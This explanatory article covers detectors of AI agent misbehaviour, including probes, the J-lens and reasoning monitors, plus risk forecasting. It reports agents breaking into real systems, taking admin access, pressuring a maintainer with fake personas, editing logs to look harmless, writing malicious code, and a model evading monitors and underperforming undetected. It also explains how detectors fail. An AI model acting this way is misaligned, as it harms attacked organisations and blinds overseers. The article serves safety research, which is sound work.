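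OpenAI and Anthropic briefly paused some of their work but continued to develop new models. In the basic model, they would have had no reason to pause. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for slower development in September. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for a mechanism to slow the companies down, according to The New Indian Express. In November, Hindustan Times remarked that AI companies regularly make such calls and don't seem to act on them. The two sides in Tan's race would behave roughly like this, since each would gain if both slowed down but fears slowing down alone.

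The pattern fits the version of the model with safety investment better than the basic version. Companies spent more on monitoring and moved engineers, which made their systems safer without giving up the race for long. This is only a loose test, because the model is about deploying AGI, which nobody did in 2026.

The pauses also had a simpler cause, which is that the Hugging Face break-in harmed OpenAI much more than its rivals. OpenAI had to investigate it, apologise for it and answer to Congress. Small outbreaks therefore already do some harm to the company responsible, which gives companies good reason to prevent them and equally good reason to hide them. A penalty that applied only to incidents the public heard about would make the second step harder. Tan's deposit avoids this problem because a company loses it for deploying without certification, even if no incident ever becomes known.

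## Building detectors from incidents

Developers can look for misbehaviour in the numbers a model computes internally or in the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Researchers had detectors of both kinds before July 2026, and some had scored almost perfectly in the laboratory. Real incidents can show where such detectors fail, but too few incidents have occurred so far to train new detectors on them directly.

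### Activations, circuits and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, that encodes what the model has computed so far. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. In principle, a circuit might predict whether anyone will notice a broken rule.

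An ideal detector would find the circuit behind a kind of misbehaviour and raise an alarm whenever that circuit was active. Researchers mostly can't do this yet, so they use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect properties such as deception. A probe can show that a property is present without showing what caused it.

The simplest kind is the linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Researchers build one in five steps.

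1. They collect texts in which the behaviour occurs and texts in which it doesn't, and label them 1 and 0.
2. They run the model on each text and record the activation for every token at one layer, near the middle of the model.
3. They fit a direction, which is a list of weights that gives high scores to the texts labelled 1 and low scores to the rest.
4. They choose a threshold on separate examples, weighing false alarms against missed cases.
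5. They test the probe on new cases that differ from the training examples.

The score for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation for token $j$, $w$ is the direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the following sum as small as possible, where $\ell_i$ is the label of text $i$:

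$$-\sum_i \left[\ell_i \log s_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-s_i)\right]$$

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the average activation for some text was (1.2, 0.4, 0.6). With weights of (2, −1, 0.5) and a constant of −1, the total is 1.3 and the score is about 0.79. The probe would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same, and it takes little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

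Averaging token scores works badly on long texts. If 50 suspicious tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 2 in a text of 100 tokens but −0.97 in a text of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, and that probes using the highest score anywhere in the text did better. AI agents produce very long texts. The runs in which Claude broke into real organisations each took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

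Companies already use probes on a large scale. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to spot users asking for help with cyberattacks. The best ones were about as accurate as a language model given the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, and OpenAI added similar classifiers with GPT-5.6. But these probes look for people misusing a model, so their success doesn't show that a probe would catch an agent misbehaving on its own initiative.

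### How well probes detect new kinds of deception

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the best-known favourable result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on strategic deception excluded from training. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

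A model that deceives because training rewarded deception is a harder case. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that probes fitted only on examples in which the model complied scored near zero on deceptive examples. Probes fitted on a mixture of both kinds scored 1.000, even when reward training had taught the model to answer falsely.

A score near zero is much worse than guessing, because it means that the probe ranked nearly every pair backwards. This is probably because a compliant model says what is true, so a probe trained only on compliant examples can't distinguish what is true from what the model is about to say. When the model lies, these differ, and the probe tracks what the model is about to say. The activations contained the information needed to distinguish them, but training on compliant examples didn't teach the probe to use it.

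Further training can also break a probe by accident. The same paper cites Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who trained four models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The training never targeted the probes, but the probes' mean score outside the domain they had learned from fell to 0.376. The results varied widely, so some probes presumably still worked much better than others.

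Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the training examples matter more than the design of the probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on standard examples seemed to get worse as the models got larger. When Kumar added examples in varied writing styles, the mean AUROC on unseen styles rose to about 0.98 for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model, so the apparent decline came from the narrow range of training examples.

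In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that deception is too varied for one probe. Their best universal probe improved on the baseline by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved on it by 0.108, although they made that choice after seeing the results. Tests on artificial data suggested that a developer could achieve a similar gain if it knew the type in advance. Developers can learn the type from an outbreak by seeing which kind of deception the model used.

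Developers can't simply move a probe from one model to the next. The direction $w$ is a list of weights for one model's activations, and the same positions mean something different in another model. Developers can reuse the labelled transcripts to fit a new probe, but the new model would be reading about misbehaviour, which may not produce the same activations as misbehaving.

### Looking for misbehaviour without labelled examples

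A newer method avoids the need for labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates an activation into words. It measures how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect the model's final layer, for the current token and all later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 ordinary texts:

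$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The model might not output any of them in the current text.

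Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two model organisms, models that researchers build to show a failure so that they can study it. Marks and colleagues (2025) had made one of them by training a model to believe that the reward models scoring its answers have particular biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and to exploit those biases while hiding this from users. They then held a blind audit in which teams with different kinds of access tried to discover the hidden objective.

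The J-lens showed signs of that objective even on unrelated questions. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the response. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older tool, the logit lens, showed neither word in the model with the hidden objective.

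This test was easier than a blind audit because the researchers already knew the objective. An auditor who didn't might have overlooked the two words in a list of mostly ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

The second model organism had learned in training to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the start of its responses. The words appeared often in the cheating model and almost never in a clean version. But they were already common at an earlier stage of training, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for it. The lens may therefore have been picking up what the model had read as well as what it was inclined to do. It also showed nothing on requests unrelated to coding.

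All of these models came from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues also don't claim that all misaligned thinking passes through the part of the network that the lens reads. A model with enough practice at some misbehaviour might do it automatically and leave no trace there.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Most leading models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. A reasoning monitor reads this text together with the model's actions and flags anything suspicious. The monitor is usually another language model with written instructions, so a developer can build one without collecting training examples. It can also quote the passage that triggered an alarm, which helps the person checking it.

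This works only if the written reasoning is informative. In early September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of its break-ins, which included a test of whether its monitors would have caught them. A reasoning monitor for spotting sabotage and reckless behaviour in stored transcripts flagged only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious software package. The monitor treated the model's actions as permitted because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

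Removing the reasoning doesn't always work, though. The same monitor flagged Anthropic's internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused, and found nothing wrong in the model's actions alone. A developer would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

Other detectors performed just as unevenly. Anthropic found that its coding product's action filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic's cyber misuse classifiers would have stopped all three models, but mainly because they react to any hacking exercise, so the company doesn't use them in such tests.

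Anthropic's new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the break-ins, so this test shows only that they would catch the same behaviour again.

### What the break-ins taught Anthropic

In July Anthropic said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's actions during the break-in, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but during the break-in Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly in isolation, but explained it away while pursuing a task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and now treats it as a form of misalignment.

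Real transcripts also let researchers test what triggers the behaviour. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet was real | It acknowledged this more often but was about as likely to continue |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it had reached a live public system | It never used its original route of attack, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
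| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Action against the target went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Action against the target fell from 69% to 23% |
| Internal model | No change | It stopped attacking in 5.5% of runs |
| Internal model | The real company's name replaced with a fictional one | It never stopped |

These results suggest that different models need different detectors. A developer might check Mythos 5 for reasoning that explains away evidence, and Opus 4.7 for actions against a target that nobody had authorised. The internal model had seemed the best behaved because it stopped when it recognised a real company. In the replays it usually carried on, so stopping during the break-in may have been luck.

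Anthropic had tested all its models for misalignment before release, but never with a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. Researchers could have invented such a test at any time, but they learned from the break-ins that it was worth inventing.

The researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran each of several models through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the simulation provokes bad behaviour. The newer models misbehaved only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake.

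Researchers tested whether AI models would carry out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models did, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating during training can lead to such attacks, although it doesn't show that OpenAI's agents attacked for that reason.

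### Why a few incidents are too little training data

Anthropic's July search missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it while preparing transcripts for METR to review. It happened in January 2026, about three months before the earliest case previously known. Anthropic has now found four incidents in seven runs, all in tests from one outside company, and four of the runs attacked the same target.

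Seven examples are far too few to train a reliable probe. A linear probe on activations of $d$ numbers can perfectly separate almost any set of up to $d + 1$ examples, whatever their labels. With several thousand numbers in each activation, a probe trained on seven break-ins and a few hundred ordinary runs would fit them perfectly even if the labels were random, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the probe has learned to recognise misbehaviour.

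Seven examples are also too few for a convincing test, because a detector that catches only 65% of break-ins would still have about a 5% chance of catching all seven. The four runs against one target are nearly the same example. Counting them as one leaves four examples, and a detector that catches only 47% of break-ins would have about the same chance of catching all four.

Researchers can produce more examples by simulation. With Mythos 5 misbehaving in 82% of runs, 150 runs give about 123 examples. But these all come from the same few scenarios, and Kumar's results suggest that a probe needs varied examples more than it needs a large number of them. For now, the real incidents are more useful for testing detectors and deciding what to simulate than for training detectors.

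### Finding six runs among 141,006

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in six of them. Suppose a detector catches 99% of such runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 1,416 alarms, of which about six would be real. The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

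$$\text{precision} = \frac{cR}{cR + fH}$$

Here $R$ and $H$ are the numbers of real cases and harmless runs, $c$ is the share of real cases the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags. In this example, the precision is about 0.4%. Raising $c$ from 99% to 100% would barely change it, because nearly all alarms come from harmless runs.

| Detector | Real runs flagged | False alarms | Precision |
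|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 5.9 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 5.9 | 141 | 4% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 5.9 | 14 | 30% |
| Wrongly flags 1%, then a second check that catches 95% and makes independent errors at 1% | 5.6 | 14 | 29% |
| Wrongly flags 1%, then a second check that catches 95% but repeats half of the false alarms | 5.6 | 705 | 0.8% |

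A second check helps as much as a hundredfold reduction in false alarms, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought may raise the same false alarms and miss the same real cases. For example, both would probably miss Mythos 5's claims about a simulation.

Whether a precision of 0.4% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm sends a transcript to a reviewer, the detector has reduced the number to read from 141,006 to 1,416. One person spending an hour on each could read them in about 35 working weeks. If each alarm instead shuts down a run, the developer would interrupt 1,410 harmless runs to stop six harmful ones, and its staff would soon want to switch the detector off.

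Kramár and colleagues built a two-stage detector of this kind for cyber misuse. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When the language model handled about 8% of cases, the combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone and cost roughly one-fiftieth as much.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a much larger search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. If all seven runs were in that collection, they made up about one in 69 million transcripts. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts would have raised 4.8 million false alarms.

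The first stage of this search checked whether the model had an opportunity to do harm and ignored what it said about its intentions. That makes this stage hard to fool, but it would miss an agent that misbehaved inside Anthropic's own systems without going online. The second stage relied on the judgement of a Claude model, which Anthropic's other tests had shown can be misled by biased reasoning. The search is good evidence that there were few other obvious break-ins, but weaker evidence that there were few with a plausible excuse.

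### How detectors stop working

Penalising a model whenever a detector raises an alarm can ruin the detector, because the model may learn to avoid only what gets caught, as Carlsmith warned about lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which detectors that judge single tokens became highly vulnerable to this problem, while those that take the highest score in a text remained robust. A developer can also keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the trained model.

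Models can also recognise tests. Gurnee and colleagues examined a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the model that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the situation was a test.

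The researchers then removed the activation patterns associated with those words. The model now wrote in only 3% of runs that it was in a test, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test explained only part of its good behaviour. A developer that relied on the original result would have estimated the rate of blackmail as zero.

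During its break-in, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. It treated the real world as a test and behaved worse as a result. Its activations may have contained a warning. Anthropic examined 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, using a tool that describes activations in sentences. For 44 of them, the tool's description suggested the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes makes things up.

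Newer models may also reveal less to monitors that read their reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports that it scored 60.9% on OpenAI's test of this ability, up from 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

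OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. It reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Any fall in recorded incidents could mean that the model misbehaves less or that monitors notice less. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but its findings on monitoring make the second harder to dismiss.

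The design of future models could make written reasoning even less useful. Astra passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, which lets it do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

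OpenAI concludes that developers need methods that don't depend on written reasoning, which would include probes and tools like the J-lens. But probes need labelled examples, and investigators of the 2026 incidents relied heavily on written reasoning to work out what the agents were trying to do. If that reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will also find it harder to label the next incident correctly, and the probes they train on it will be worse.

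## Estimating larger risks from small incidents

Developers use detectors to find misbehaviour that is already happening. To decide whether a new model is safe to release, they also need to forecast failures that nobody has seen yet, often from only a few small incidents. They can count those incidents, extrapolate from tests in which the model nearly failed, or work out how close each incident came to something worse.

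### What 10 runs in 122 can show

In AISI's July tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Another 122 runs would probably have given a different count, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A Wilson interval is a range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of runs, its ends are

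$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z$ at 1.96, which gives a 95% interval, the range is 4.5% to 14.4%.

There were large differences between models that can't be seen in the average. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% range |
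|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 6.8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The limit for the five other models comes from the rule of three, a shortcut for cases where nothing has gone wrong. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, which is 6.8% for 44 runs. But those runs were split among five models. If one model had nine of them, it could misbehave 28% of the time and still have a 5% chance of a clean record.

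The runs weren't independent, although all these ranges assume they were. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 61 independent ones, the overall range would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

### Why the rate does not carry over to products

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, given the agents open internet access and set them a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the task. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading the figures as a failure rate for AI products on sale. But the set-up doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

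A rate for ordinary use would have to cover every situation in which people use the product:

$$\text{rate in use} = \sum_c s_c \times r_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the share of tasks that put an agent in situation $c$, and $r_c$ is how often it misbehaves there. AISI measured $r_c$ for one unusual situation. If one ordinary task in 10,000 put an agent in a similar position, that situation alone would cause about eight incidents per million tasks. But nobody has published a figure for that share.

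Anthropic's July search found six break-ins in 141,006 hacking tests, a rate about 1,900 times lower than AISI's. AISI also counted actions that fell short of a break-in, which accounts for some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from which runs each organisation included.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an OpenAI method for measuring misbehaviour under more realistic conditions. It runs a new model on the opening parts of past conversations and grades what the model does next, so the mix of situations comes from real use. However, people may give a more capable model different work, and old conversations won't reveal failures that only become possible with new tools.

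*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that the method becomes less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer. By the rule of three, a developer that finds no misbehaviour in 100,000 conversations can only rule out rates above about 3 in 100,000, and a rate that high would mean 30,000 incidents in a billion conversations.

### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to see

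A test that produces no harmful answers can still give evidence of how close the model came to failing. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or estimate it by running the same prompt many times.

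Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps.

1. They find the elicitation probability $p$ of every prompt in a test set.
2. They convert each one into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
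4. They extend the line to the one-in-$n$ prompt that they expect to meet in a deployment of $n$ prompts, and convert its score back into a probability.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer once in $10^6$ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The line implies that it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt in 100,000 would therefore produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the test did so more than 0.01% of the time.

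Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, and forecasting too high is safer than forecasting too low. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a developer relying on a single forecast could be badly wrong. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first 72% figure, the ones that missed by more than a factor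 of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The researchers also tried to forecast misaligned actions. They gave a Claude model up to 90,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions. One answer to each question involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made the model favour the bad answer. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does as an agent with real tools.

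In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a more basic weakness. Using real prompts labelled toxic in a dataset, they forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

The method assumes that the test set includes every kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, 0.32% of prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts would miss them all about 87% of the time, but a deployment of 891 prompts would usually include at least one. If a model responds quite differently to these rare prompts, fitting the line more carefully to results from the common ones will not help.

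They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In that experiment, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures much less likely. They tried this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model could learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

Outbreaks can help with the problem of missing prompts by revealing kinds of situation that nobody had thought to test, as Anthropic's break-ins did. So an outbreak can improve a forecast even if the sample is much too small to give a useful rate.

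Researchers can also make rare failures common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to do this by altering a model's activations to produce an unsafe version. Researchers take $N$ answers from the unsafe version and correct for the alteration:

$$P(\text{harm}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \frac{p(o_i)}{q(o_i)}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if answer $o_i$ is harmful and 0 if not, $p$ is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and $q$ is the unsafe version's probability of giving it. If 100 answers in 1,000 are harmful and the unsafe version was 100,000 times more likely to give each one, the original model's rate of harmful answers is about one in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This objection matters little for harmful text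 that nobody outside sees, but AISI's tests showed that it matters a good deal for agents with internet access.

### How close an incident came to something worse

A forecast of how often agents will break out doesn't show how a breakout could become a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied the equivalent question for reactors since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is a small event that contains some of the steps of a larger accident. In 1978 an expert committee recommended analysing precursors, but the NRC set up the programme only after the Three Mile Island accident (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

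The NRC's analysts start with something that really happened, such as a stuck valve, and ask which barriers still stood between it and damage to the reactor core. They draw an event tree, a branching diagram in which each barrier either works or fails. The chance of following one path to core damage is the product of the failures along it:

$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{event}) = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k$$

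Each $f$ is the chance that a barrier fails, given that the earlier ones on the path have failed. The analysts add up the chances of all the paths that end in core damage. In a made-up example, operators have a 5% chance of not closing a backup valve, and emergency cooling then has a 2% chance of failing, so this path has a chance of one in 1,000.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage given that event is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. If equipment was broken but no accident had begun, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

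Analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports covering 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every four years for 100 reactors. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was one-fourteenth as high. Sattison credits safety improvements for the lower risk, but warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's results, because it kept changing how it selected and analysed events.

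### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio started to close a valve that supplied water to one of the steam generators. The reactor lost some of its cooling and the pressure rose. NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that a relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. The gauge operators used to judge the coolant level went to its maximum, even though coolant was escaping through the valve. After about 25 minutes, an operator realised that the relief valve was open, and closed another valve behind it.

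The accident at Three Mile Island began almost exactly the same way 18 months later, according to the introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the earlier incident. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. At Three Mile Island the relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

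People had noticed the danger at Davis-Besse. On 1 November 1977, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo about a concern that he and a colleague had discussed after the event. NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* refers to newspaper reports that the company's analyses might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, or greatly reduced its consequences, if operators of similar plants had received them in time. Those are press claims, but the information plainly did little good inside the company.

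It is less clear that a precursor score would have helped. The NRC's programme later scored the Davis-Besse event at one in 1,000, only just enough to count as significant. The NRC lists ten other significant precursors between that event and Three Mile Island. Eight of them scored higher, including one at the Rancho Seco plant in California that scored three in ten, so a regulator who ranked events by score would have studied several others first.

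The total of all eleven scores, about 0.37, would have been more informative, since it suggests that a core-damage accident somewhere in those 18 months was quite likely. But analysts calculated these scores after Three Mile Island, when they already knew what kind of accident to look for.

### Applying the method to AI agents

An analyst could draw an event tree for the AISI agent that tried to get malicious code into a public project. If the maintainer had a 20% chance of approving the code, and users then had a 25% chance of installing it before anyone noticed, an attempted attack would have a 5% chance of succeeding. If the next model were more persuasive and raised the chance of approval to 50%, the chance of success would rise to 12.5%.

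These numbers are invented, and the main difficulty is replacing them with real ones. Nuclear analysts can look up how often a pump has failed to start, but there is no comparable record of how often maintainers give in to pressure from fake personas, and the rate would change with each new model. Unlike a faulty pump, an agent may also try to defeat every barrier in turn, so the analyst can't assume that a barrier will hold just because it usually does.

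The law requires reactor owners to report safety failures, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant who would notice if an owner failed to report one. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. The public ledger of AI agent incidents held only 59 entries at the end of October 2026, and companies had voluntarily disclosed many of them.

The event tree would still be useful without reliable numbers. In the Hugging Face case, it would show that the agents got past nearly every technical barrier in their way, and that the damage stayed limited largely because they were trying to fool a scorer. Investigators could then ask what agents with a different aim could have done with the same access.

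### Why there is no fixed ratio of small to large accidents

It would be much simpler to multiply the number of small incidents by a constant. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed one in 1931, when he claimed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People usually draw this as a triangle, and some managers have inferred that reducing small accidents will reduce serious ones in proportion.

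The proportion holds only if small and large accidents have the same causes. A factory can prevent a hundred cut fingers without making its boiler any less likely to explode. The count at the bottom of the triangle also depends on how many small accidents people report, so a campaign to improve reporting would raise the predicted number of deaths.

Even among the NRC's carefully screened events, the ratio of low-scoring to high-scoring precursors was unstable. In 1984 there were 8 precursors with scores between one in a million and one in 100,000, and 17 with scores above one in 10,000. In 1996 there were 7 in the lower range and 3 in the higher, and in 1997 there were 3 and none. Some of this variation came from small numbers and changes in the analysts' methods, but applying the 1984 ratio to the 7 low-scoring precursors in 1996 would have predicted about 15 high-scoring ones, five times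 the actual number.

For AI agents, the ratio of small incidents to large ones would probably also change as developers trained away the misbehaviour they could see. Small incidents could then fall by 90% while the risk of a large one stayed the same or rose.

### Watching for signs of lost control

Intelligence agencies often have to warn of attacks whose likelihood they can't estimate from past failure rates. They list in advance what an enemy would probably do first and then watch for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method, called indications and warning, to the risk that people will no longer be able to restrain or correct an AI system. An indicator is a behaviour that would in theory suggest loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

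The institute proposes seven indicators. The last column of this table applies them to the incidents of 2026.

| Indicator | What it covers | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned | No clear case |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control | Invented people who pressed a maintainer, and the July message board |
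| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | The AISI agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | No clear case |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Taking access or permissions beyond set limits | Administrator-level access at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that had worked in training | Possibly the effort to fool a scorer |
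| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | No clear case |

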